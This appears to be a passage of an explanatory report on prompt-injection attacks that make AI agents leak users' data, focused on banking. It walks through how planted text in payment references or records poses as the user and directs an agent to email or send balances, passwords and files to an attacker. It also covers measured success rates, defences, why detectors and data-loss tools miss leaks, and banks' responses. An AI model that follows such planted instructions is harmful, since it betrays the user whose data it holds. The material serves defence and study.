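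A check also has to cover every product that needs it. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger warned that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the new safeguard. In April 2026 PromptArmor found that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would leak emails through an image that submitted a Google Form. Codex had recently gained features for office work, and the user only had to ask for help sorting her inbox. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* lists a company's financial planning among the stolen messages. The attack was nearly the same as the one on Superhuman, and it worked three months after OpenAI had described a check that should have stopped it. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

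## An experiment with a simulated banking agent

Most of the demonstrations described so far show that an attack can succeed, but not how often it does. Measuring an attack success rate requires repeating an attack many times under the same conditions, which is hard with a live bank account. Positive Security, for instance, did not want to send its own bank too many one-cent payments containing code. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, avoided the problem by attacking an agent at a fictitious bank.

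The experiment tested models released between 2023 and 2025, so the success rates are out of date. But it also compared different kinds of data and banking tasks, and those comparisons help explain which requests put a customer's data at risk.

### The simulated bank

The researchers used AgentDojo, an agent-testing framework that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office with email and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The banking suite has 11 tools and 16 user tasks. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file, add up a month's spending, or refund a friend. In one task, the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely, much like the workflow request in PromptArmor's test of ChatGPT for Google Sheets.

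AgentDojo already included attacks, some of which leaked data. In those, however, the stolen data came from a source that the attacker controlled, such as an email containing a security code. Alizadeh and colleagues wrote new attacks that went after anything the agent had seen while doing its task. A run went as follows:

1. The user gives the agent an ordinary banking task.
2. The agent uses a tool to fetch the records it needs, and some of the text it receives comes from the attacker.
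3. The planted text poses as an urgent message from the user. It asks the agent to email some of her personal data to an outside address before finishing the task.
4. If the attack works, the agent sends the data to the attacker.

The researchers assumed that the user is honest and that the attacker can put any text into the records but can't change the developer's instructions. They also assumed that the attacker knows how the agent retrieves its data, which they acknowledge is not typical of real products. The attack used email to send the data out. A bank's own chatbot would probably have no tool for emailing strangers, but an agent connected to both a bank account and an inbox would.

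Early trials showed that the models became more cautious when the planted text mentioned a password. The researchers therefore wrote four versions of the request:

- the account balance and address
- the account balance and password
- the account balance, password and address
- the password alone

The researchers paired each version with each of the 16 tasks, making 64 combinations. They ran these on six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Llama 3 (70B) and Llama 4 (17B) from Meta.

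The researchers recorded the attack success rate and two measures of usefulness: the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, and the share it completed under attack without causing harmful side effects.

### How often the attacks worked

About 20% of the attacks succeeded against most of the models, and 40% succeeded against Llama 4. An attack counted as a success if the agent leaked any of the requested data, for example if it sent the balance but withheld the password.

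Most models also completed 15 to 50 percentage points fewer tasks under attack. Some of this drop is due to the definition of completion, which excludes tasks where the agent leaks data, even if it pays the bill it was asked to pay. This may explain GPT-4o's whole drop. In the detailed results, it completed 87.5% of tasks without an attack and 79.7% under attack, a difference of five combinations out of 64, and exactly five attacks succeeded. But a model that completes 50 points fewer tasks while leaking data in 20% of runs must often have failed at the task without leaking anything, so an attack can leave a bill unpaid even when the attacker gets no data.

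GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better under attack than without one, but with so few tasks, this is probably noise. The paper's figures for undefended GPT-4o also range from 7.8% to almost 17% in different parts of the study, so small differences between models or defences don't mean much.

Part of that range comes from a test of how much the attacker needed to know. When the planted text correctly named both the user and the model, 16.8% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, compared with 12.7% when it named neither. Attacks that used a wrong name succeeded slightly less often than those that used no name. An attacker who sends a customer a payment will often already know the customer's name, but may have to guess which model the bank uses.

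### Why balances leaked more easily than passwords

The request for a balance and an address was the most effective, succeeding 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama 4. The request for a password alone failed every time against every model except Llama 4. An average success rate of around 20% can therefore include one request that almost always succeeds and another that almost always fails.

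In sample replies, the agents explained that giving out a password would be a security risk. When the attacker asked for several things at once, an agent would often withhold the password and disclose the rest. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably caused this, though they didn't test the explanation directly. It is plausible, because an assistant rarely has a good reason to repeat a password, whereas customers often ask for their balances and a bank couldn't use a model trained to refuse those requests.

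The models were more likely to disclose the password when the attacker requested it as part of a longer list. When the attacker asked for a balance and a password, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 disclosed the password, in 18.75% and 12.5% of runs respectively. When the attacker also asked for the address, most of the models disclosed the password at least once. The researchers saw the same trend with other data they classed as highly sensitive, including passport numbers, card numbers and three-digit card security codes.

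The researchers classed account balances as less sensitive, along with dates of birth and email addresses. That may match how the models behave, but a balance can be more useful to a fraudster than many of the details a model would withhold.

A model's caution about passwords also does little to help if the agent sends whole files. In PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork, the planted text only had to direct the agent to a large file, which happened to contain partial Social Security numbers.

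### Why simple lookups were the most exposed

Sixteen tasks are a small sample of what people ask a bank to do, so Alizadeh and colleagues used language models to help write 32 more. They tested GPT-4o on all 48, which covered nine categories of service, from loans and cards to customer support, and more than 30 types of personal data. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time in most categories, although the overall rate in the detailed results was 11.4%.

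The agent was most vulnerable when the user asked about her accounts, changed her profile or login settings, or dealt with security alerts. It was less vulnerable when she made payments or asked about her transactions. The researchers attribute this difference to planted text working better when it resembles the user's own request. If the user has asked for her balance, looking up her details is already part of the agent's task, and once it has fetched the data the attacker wants, it only has to send the email. An agent halfway through paying a bill would have to switch to an unrelated task.

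This explanation fits most but not all of the results. Questions about transactions also involve retrieving data, yet they were among the safer tasks. Many required the agent to calculate something or act on the result, such as sending back the difference after a friend had paid too much. Having a clear next step may make an agent less likely to stray from its task, though the experiment did not isolate that effect.

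The scoring could also have inflated the success rate for simple lookups. In the researchers' outline of a related test, data counts as leaked if it appears anywhere in the agent's output. If this experiment used the same rule and the output included the answer shown to the user, giving a customer the balance she asked for would have counted as a leak. This probably explains little of the result, because one defence cut the success rate to 1% on the same 48 tasks while the agent still answered customers' questions.

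### Four defences and what they cost

Alizadeh and colleagues tried four defences that AgentDojo provides, again on GPT-4o.

The delimiter defense puts markers around any text a tool returns and tells the model to ignore commands between them. A detector is a separate, smaller model that scans the text and stops the agent if it finds an attack. Repeating the instructions means giving the model the user's request again after each tool call, so the planted text is not the last text in its input. With tool filtering, the agent restricts itself to the tools the user's task requires.

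The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Tasks completed (16 tasks) | Attacks succeeded (16 tasks) | Tasks completed (48 tasks) | Attacks succeeded (48 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Delimiters | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| Detector | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
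| Repeated instructions | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Tool filtering | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |

Delimiters hardly helped, since the model can still follow an instruction inside the markers.

The detector stopped nearly all the attacks but reduced the agent's usefulness by almost half. The runs that measured usefulness contained no attacks, so the lost tasks were presumably due to false alarms, in which the detector misclassified ordinary banking text as an attack and halted the agent. The attacks in this experiment were fairly crude, and such a detector would have been less effective against the kind of text that got past bunq's filter.

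Repeating the user's instructions seemed to stop every attack on the first 16 tasks, but the agent completed only a quarter of those tasks, so it had fewer chances to leak anything. On the larger set, the defended agent was nearly as useful as the undefended one, and 7.3% of attacks succeeded. A bank that had tested this defence only on the smaller set would have overestimated both how much it reduces the agent's usefulness and how well it stops attacks.

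Tool filtering did best on the larger set, where it stopped almost all the attacks without reducing usefulness. An agent that only needs to look up a balance doesn't need email, and in this experiment an agent without email had no way to send data out. On the original 16 tasks, however, filtering cut the completion rate from 87.5% to 50%. Most of the added tasks are simpler, but many of the original ones take several steps, such as reading a file and then changing a payment, and it may be hard to tell in advance which tools they will need.

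Tool filtering also works only when the task doesn't require a tool that can send data out. If a user asks an agent to email her monthly figures to her accountant, the filter has to leave the email tool available, and planted text could change the recipient. The researchers did not test their attacks against CaMeL, a design in which a system outside the model enforces rules on data.

### Newer models against stronger attackers

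The planted text in this experiment would probably fail almost every time against the best models of 2026. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that its models had reached the limit of what most public tests of prompt injection could measure.

Some attacks still succeed in harder tests. The security firm Gray Swan built one such test with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It uses attacks that worked against several models in the firm's public competitions, where people try to hijack agents. The scenarios include stealing private data and making unintended payments. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of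 the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another company, with attackers succeeding 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. For most of the other models, that rate was between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its successes and failures. For browser agents, Anthropic tests with attacks written by professionals. The table below gives results from the July and September cards. Claude ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in its publicly available form, which may have included extra safeguards.

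| Test | Model | Single attempts that succeeded | Result of repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
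| Browser tasks, September | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 scenarios within 10 attempts |
| Browser tasks, September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios within 10 attempts |
| Coding tasks, earlier Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Coding tasks, stronger Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |

Opus 5 did worse on the September benchmark than on the July one, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. In the coding tests, only the attacker, Shade, changed. Gray Swan trained the new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and Shade's success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%.

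These figures can't be compared directly with the 20% that Alizadeh and colleagues found, because their attacks used the same simple wording throughout, whereas Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive assumption, since a real attacker doesn't usually know the details of the target and can't make hundreds of attempts unnoticed. A bank can reasonably expect fewer successful attacks than the stronger Shade achieved, but it can't assume that a determined attacker would succeed no more often than the 0.1% measured on a fixed collection of attacks.

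Users may not always get the model they chose, because Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests, mainly ones that look related to hacking, to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger Shade, 56.87% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, all on requests that Opus 4.8 had answered. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Handovers were much rarer in the browser tests, but they accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

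Newer or larger models are not always harder to mislead. Without safeguards, only 0.28% of the browser attacks succeeded against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, about a tenth of the rate for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's later releases seem to have continued the general improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5. Progress in cheap models matters because companies often choose them for routine work, and PromptArmor's main attack on Claude Cowork targeted an earlier Haiku.

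Anthropic's strongest safeguards for browser agents separately check incoming text and the agent's actions. With both checks on, none of the attacks in the September browser test succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who had practised on them.

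### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

A low success rate protects a user less well if her agent encounters attacks again and again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

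1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% and n is 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred one-cent payments with planted text in the reference would cost a dollar.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
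| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

At the 20% success rate that Alizadeh and colleagues measured, an attacker would probably succeed within four attempts. At 0.1%, the attacker would need about 700 for an even chance. Cutting the success rate to a tenth means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps more against someone who has to send payments from a bank account than against someone who can send unlimited email.

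The same formula shows how much a clean test result can prove. Anthropic's browser test made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, for a total of 1,100 attempts per model. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.27% would have about a one in twenty chance of showing no failures. If the ten attempts at each scenario were so similar that they amounted to one, a safeguard with a true failure rate of 2.7% would have the same chance.

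### When the attempts are not independent

The formula usually overstates the danger when an attacker repeats the same attack on the same task. Suppose 1% of attacks in a test succeed on average. If every task has a 1% chance of going wrong on each attempt, a hundred attempts at one task give the attacker a 63% chance of success. But if one task in a hundred always goes wrong and the others never do, the attacker's chance is still 1%, because repeating an attack on a safe task achieves nothing.

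Published results fall between these extremes. In the July browser test, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, ten attempts per scenario would have succeeded at least once in about 98% of scenarios, but they did so in only 81 of 129, or 63%. In September, five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded during tasks that involved controlling a computer screen, all in the same scenario.

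The gap widens with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6, when it was operating a screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If those attempts were independent, at least one of the first 30 would almost certainly have succeeded.

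This is only partly reassuring for someone who uses an agent for the same job every day. Repeated attacks may never succeed if the job is resistant, but if it is vulnerable, the agent may leak data within a few days. The user can't tell from an average which kind of job it is.

The formula can also understate the danger because it treats p as fixed, while an attacker who revises the text after each failure may have a better chance with the next attempt. A failed attack on a stranger's agent usually sends nothing back for him to learn from, but he can practise on his own account with the same assistant. Alizadeh and colleagues spent about $10 on the 256 attack runs in their first test of defences, or about four cents a run. After this practice, his first attack on a customer may be far more likely to succeed than a published average suggests.

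When an attacker sends one text to many people, the expected number of victims is the number of recipients times the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a success rate of 0.1%, a million inboxes would yield a thousand victims on average. The actual number varies more when the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Many recipients use the same model for similar tasks, so a text that works on one agent may work on a large share of the others, while most texts work on almost none. An attacker who can send several different texts needs only one of them to work.

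These calculations depend on how many attempts the attacker can make before somebody stops him. If a bank notices the strange references and blocks the payer after three payments, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 3% chance of success.

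## Agents in customer accounts at US banks, and the difficulty of spotting theft

A bank that notices an attack can stop it after a few attempts. But in October 2026, people at large US banks told the news site Axios that they often couldn't tell who was directing the AI agents in their customers' accounts.

Mills (2026), in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, reported on 22 October that major banks were detecting other companies' agents inside customer accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their usernames and passwords, but the banks considered this access unauthorised because most of them require people to log in themselves. The next day, in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills explained that many of the cases involved only customers giving their passwords to agents the banks hadn't vetted.

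Some banks also recorded agents contacting call centres or taking steps that didn't seem to follow from the user's instructions. An executive at one bank said the bank struggled to tell agents apart and to know whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue and got into the account.

Mills relied on unnamed sources and gave no figures for the number of agents, accounts or losses. "Rogue" could describe several different events. An agent may have misunderstood its user or taken a step the user didn't foresee, such as contacting the bank. Planted text may have misdirected the agent, or a criminal may have been running a separate agent with a stolen password. A bank would have trouble using its own records to tell which of these had happened, and Mills did not report that any bank had confirmed a hijacking or a theft of data.

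Mills described Morgan Stanley as one of the banks racing to contain the risk, and her sources said it had begun to block third-party agents. A spokesperson for the bank said it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements can be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution. The spokesperson's statement also doesn't rule out that customers had let well-behaved agents into their accounts. And if Morgan Stanley has the same difficulty as the other banks in telling what an agent is doing, it could have missed a hijacked agent on its platform.

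### The new restrictions

Several banks had announced limits shortly before the Axios report. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, links them to Meta's September launch of a personal assistant called Muse. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents from client accounts until it had built its own tools to protect customers. Bank of America wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account, and said its limits would stay until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises.

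In November, banks changed their contracts with customers. PYMNTS reported two of the changes in *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) and *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). The Korean journalist 송 described them more fully in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026), drawing on American technology sites.

| Bank | Reported measures, October and November 2026 |
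|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents from client accounts |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits and asks customers not to share passwords with AI assistants |
| Citi | Bars third-party agents from logging in, and holds customers responsible if they let one in anyway |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents, according to Axios's sources |
| PNC and Citizens | Hold customers responsible for what their agents do |
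| Wells Fargo | Treats an agent as the customer's representative, so its transactions count as authorised |

### The arguments over blocking

The banks' security argument is sound, if limited. A bank cannot check what a user told her agent, and researchers have repeatedly shown that planted text can redirect an agent. If the agent can also make payments, the money may be gone before anyone notices. According to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

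The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo has warned that AI assistants might automatically move customers' idle cash to wherever it earns the most. The average US current account pays 0.1%, while other accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Apollo estimates that paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

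The security problem is real despite this motive, but the motive is a reason to ask whether a bank could protect customers without a ban. eMarketer's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown* argues that security and liability are reasonable grounds for shutting out other companies only when a financial institution lacks the resources to build another means of access. The largest US banks clearly have those resources. Customers have a legitimate interest in using software they choose to compare accounts or find avoidable fees, and a bank's own assistant isn't necessarily safer, as the attack on bunq's assistant showed.

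A ban may also be hard to enforce. A bank can recognise an agent that identifies itself or connects from a known company's servers. But an agent in the customer's own browser uses her cookie, device and internet connection, so the bank may mistake it for her. If the bank does block the agent, the customer can still download her statements and put them in the agent's working folder, where the bank can't limit or revoke access to the data.

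Bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that the industry needs a middle ground. Most banks have settled on read-only access or are moving towards it.

### What read-only access prevents

Banks already give read-only access to budgeting applications such as Quicken. An agent could likewise use a token that lets it see a customer's records but not make payments. The customer wouldn't have to share her password, and the bank could tell the agent's requests from her own.

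Data theft would still be possible, because it requires only read access to the account. Nadia's agent never made a payment in the earlier example, and a read-only token would have let it see her transactions and balance. The token would restrict the agent only at the bank. The bank has no control over what the agent does on other websites, and the agent may still be able to send email, fill in forms and open any web address.

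Read-only access closes one route for stealing data, because the agent can no longer send information out through the bank itself, for example in the reference of a payment to the attacker. It also stops a hijacked agent from moving money, the most damaging thing it could do. But people may treat a read-only connection as harmless and leave it running for years, which would give an attacker more chances to reach the data.

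Banks could make read-only access safer by making it narrower. To add up last month's grocery spending, an agent needs one month of transactions from one account, not the savings balance, seven years of statements or the full account number. The bank could also leave out payment references unless the customer asked for them, which would keep out text planted by a payer. The agent's access token could expire when the task is finished. These limits would reduce what an attacker can take, but he could still take whatever data the task requires.

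### Rules on data sharing

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, gives Americans a right to electronic copies of their financial records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote a rule to implement this right but is now rewriting it, and eMarketer already calls the original rule defunct. Even the original covered only deposit accounts, digital wallets and credit cards, and left out investment accounts, which may hold most of a wealthy customer's money.

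In early August, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026) reported that the White House was reviewing the new proposal. The earlier rule barred banks from charging other companies for access to customers' data. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was moving to lift this ban. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the details of the fees.

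If a bank charges for every connection through its data service, an AI company can avoid the fees by having its agent log in through the bank's website as the customer. High fees could therefore encourage the kind of access that banks find hardest to identify and limit.

### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what consumers lose when someone takes money from their account without authority. A customer who reports a stolen login within two business days of learning of the theft generally loses no more than $50. The limit applies only if the transfer was unauthorised, and the banks' new terms target that condition.

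According to 송, Citi's terms treat a customer who gives an agent her login as having authorised everything it does, even when it misunderstands her or exceeds her instructions. If the login leaks to another person or agent, Citi treats their actions as authorised too. Citi accepts no duty to check whether an agent is doing what its user asked. Citi's terms make an exception where the law provides otherwise. Wells Fargo's terms likewise apply even to transactions that the customer didn't want or intend.

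The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation E partly supports the banks. If a consumer lets someone use her account and that person exceeds the authority she gave, she is fully liable for the transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them from that person. The examples involve people, such as relatives and colleagues, but not software. The interpretation also counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it got the login from the consumer by fraud or robbery.

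Neither provision clearly covers a transfer made by a hijacked agent. The bank can argue that the customer chose the agent and gave it her login, so she is liable when it exceeds her authority. She can reply that a criminal directed the transfer and that she never gave him access. But he never obtained her login either, because he only supplied the text that her agent followed. No court or regulator appears to have decided such a case. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids contracts that waive the rights it gives consumers, so a bank can't settle the matter by declaring every transfer authorised in its contract.

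Financial services lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect these questions to lead to litigation. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were looking at whether banks were unfairly making customers liable. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) named California as one state examining the issue.

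Regulation E wouldn't help a customer who has lost only data, because it covers transfers of money and she has no transfer to dispute. Under Citi's terms, the bank may share a customer's information, including sensitive personal details, with an agent she has given access to her account, and its privacy policy doesn't cover what the agent then does with that information. Any claim she has would probably be against the agent's provider, and she would first have to discover the theft.

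### What each observer can see

Three parties could have recorded some part of the theft from Nadia.

| Observer | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | A valid session reading transactions and a balance | What Nadia asked for, and the request to the outside server |
| The agent's provider | Her prompt, the text of the pages, and the agent's tool calls | What she wanted beyond what she typed |
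| Whoever runs her network | Encrypted connections to the bank, the provider and an outside server | The balance, and the reason for the connection |

The bank's record looks ordinary because customers often check their balance after looking at their transactions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a payments conference where panelists discussed a related problem with shopping agents, in which a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The bank can at least show the customer the amount and merchant of a purchase, but when an agent leaks data, the harmful step happens outside the bank's systems.

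The provider is in the best position to detect the theft. When its servers run the model, they handle Nadia's request, the reference line with the planted text, and the model's instruction to open an outside address containing her balance. Anyone who read these would see at once that the instruction had nothing to do with her request. But the provider may not keep the records for long, and customers have good reasons to want their banking pages deleted. To look for thefts, the provider would have to scan a lot of private financial information, probably with another model. And if an agent runs on a model installed on the user's own computer, there may be no provider with any record.

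Nadia's network carries the connection to the attacker's server. Encryption hides the full address, and therefore the balance, but the network's operator can usually see the server's name and how much data went to it. A company could notice that a finance employee's computer contacted an unfamiliar site a second after visiting the bank, but this is very common because web pages load adverts and images from many other sites. On a home network, usually nobody is watching. If the agent works in a cloud browser, the request starts in the provider's data centre and never crosses the user's network. If the data leaves through a service the company already trusts, the server's name won't look suspicious.

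### Which evidence would reveal a theft

The clearest evidence of theft is an outgoing request that contains bank data and that the user didn't ask for. An investigator would need the user's prompt, the text the agent read, and the full outgoing address or message. The provider would have all three if it kept them. The user's browser history might also contain the address if the agent worked in the user's own browser and the attacker's server didn't redirect the browser to a harmless page.

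The bank can confirm that the figure in the outgoing address was Nadia's balance at that moment. It also has a record of the payment that carried the planted text and of the account that sent it. If the provider told the bank about one such payment, the bank could search for payments with similar references and find other customers the attacker had targeted, including those whose agents had ignored the text.

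To spot the theft, the bank and the agent's provider have to match their records, and they have no obvious way to do it. The bank identifies the customer by her account, the provider identifies her by her subscription, and they share no number for the session. Confidentiality duties also make both companies cautious about sharing. The attacker's server has the most direct evidence, a log of the stolen figures, but investigators would usually need to know about the theft before they could find the server.

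### Why data-loss-prevention tools miss a summary

Many companies use data-loss-prevention (DLP) tools to inspect outgoing email, uploads and web traffic for confidential material. A basic rule detects text in a recognisable format, such as a 16-digit payment card number. More elaborate tools store short codes, called fingerprints, computed from passages of confidential documents, and check whether the same passages appear in outgoing traffic. Some tools also check for labels the company has attached to files.

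These methods all depend on the data keeping its original form, but language models constantly change the form of what they read. If an agent reduces a 30-page forecast to two sentences, the summary doesn't carry the file's label, and it may share no passage with the original, in which case its fingerprint won't match. The summary can still contain what a competitor most wants to know, such as the lowest price the company would accept in a sale. PromptArmor's attack on Claude for Excel sent out a summary of this kind.

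A bank balance can go unnoticed in a web address even when the agent copies it exactly, because it is only a few digits long and ordinary addresses contain many numbers that identify products, pages and visitors. A rule that blocked every address containing a four-digit number would block much of the web.

Newer tools use a language model to detect confidential information in a message, however it is worded. This should catch some summaries that the older methods miss. But employees often ask agents to summarise confidential documents for legitimate reasons, so the tool also has to identify who is entitled to receive each summary, which is difficult to do from the text alone.

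DLP tools are more useful against cruder thefts, in which an agent uploads a whole document or a list of card numbers. They also have to be placed where the data passes in readable form, so a tool on an employee's laptop can't inspect what a cloud browser sends from someone else's data centre.

### A thousand alarms for nine thefts

Even an accurate detector would have trouble spotting theft, because nearly all agent sessions are presumably innocent. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which attackers have hijacked 10. A detector that catches 90% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 9 hijacked sessions and about 1,000 innocent ones. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare crime.

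- Real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

The bank gets about 1,009 alarms, of which only nine are thefts. If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes about 250 hours. The analyst has only the bank's records to go on, and the thefts may look just like the false alarms in them. After a few hundred false alarms in a row, people tend to stop looking carefully.

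Changing the detector's accuracy shows where improvement would help.

| Detector | Thefts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Cutting false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real far more than catching every theft would. For about half its alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only one innocent session in 100,000. Published detectors have much higher false-alarm rates. When Wang and colleagues tested BrowseSafe, it wrongly flagged at least 7% of clean web pages. Rates for pages and sessions aren't directly comparable, but a 7% false-alarm rate across a million sessions would mean 70,000 false alarms.

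A larger share of the alarms would be real if attackers hijacked many accounts at once. With 1,000 hijacked sessions in the million, the original detector would raise about 1,900 alarms, of which 900 would be real. The bank could also group alarms that have something in common. If forty of them involved customers who had each just received one cent from the same account, the group would be worth an analyst's time. A thief who targets only one company's finance director would leave no such pattern.

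How much the false alarms matter also depends on how the bank responds. Customers would tolerate the bank asking a thousand people out of a million to log in again, but they would be furious if it froze a thousand accounts to stop nine thefts. The bank can ask Nadia whether she told her agent to read her transactions, but that doesn't help much because she will truthfully say yes. The provider could ask her, before the data leaves, whether she wants to send her balance to a website she has never heard of.

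### Identifying agents and signing their requests

Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, suggests that giving agents digital identities and managing them better may solve many of the problems banks have with rogue agents. If an agent identifies itself, the bank can apply rules designed for agents, such as hiding account numbers or refusing payments, and can show the customer which agents have used her account. The bank could also cut off one provider's agents if it learned of a flaw in them.

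An agent's name is easy to fake, so a provider can sign its agent's requests. It attaches a code to each request, computed from the request's contents and a secret key. The bank checks the code using a public key that the provider has published. If the check passes, the request came from a holder of the provider's secret key, and nobody altered the signed parts on the way. This prevents a criminal with a stolen password from passing off his own software as a well-known company's agent.

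But a hijacked agent signs its requests in the same way as an uncompromised one. The signature would correctly show that Nadia's agent asked for her balance, but not why. The request to the attacker's server might also carry a valid signature, which the attacker has no reason to check.

Signatures become more useful if the customer's permission is signed too. Nadia could approve a statement that her agent may read last month's transactions once, and the bank could refuse anything else. Her agent then couldn't have opened the account overview and leaked the balance shown there, though it could still have leaked the transactions. Someone would also have to turn Nadia's request into a precise permission before the agent read any outside text, because an agent that had already read the planted instructions might ask her for more access than it needed.

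Identifying agents also works only if their providers cooperate. If a bank blocks every agent it recognises, an honest provider loses access that it could have kept by disguising its agent as a person. A bank that wants agents to identify themselves has to offer their providers something in return, such as reliable read-only access.

### Behaviour profiles and decoys

Banks have long looked for fraud by comparing account activity with the customer's habits. They could profile an agent in a similar way, by tracking how often it connects, which pages it opens and how many records it reads. If an agent that normally fetches a week of transactions downloads seven years of statements, the bank has good reason to interrupt it. But an attacker who wants only the account balance can get it while keeping the agent's activity well within its profile.

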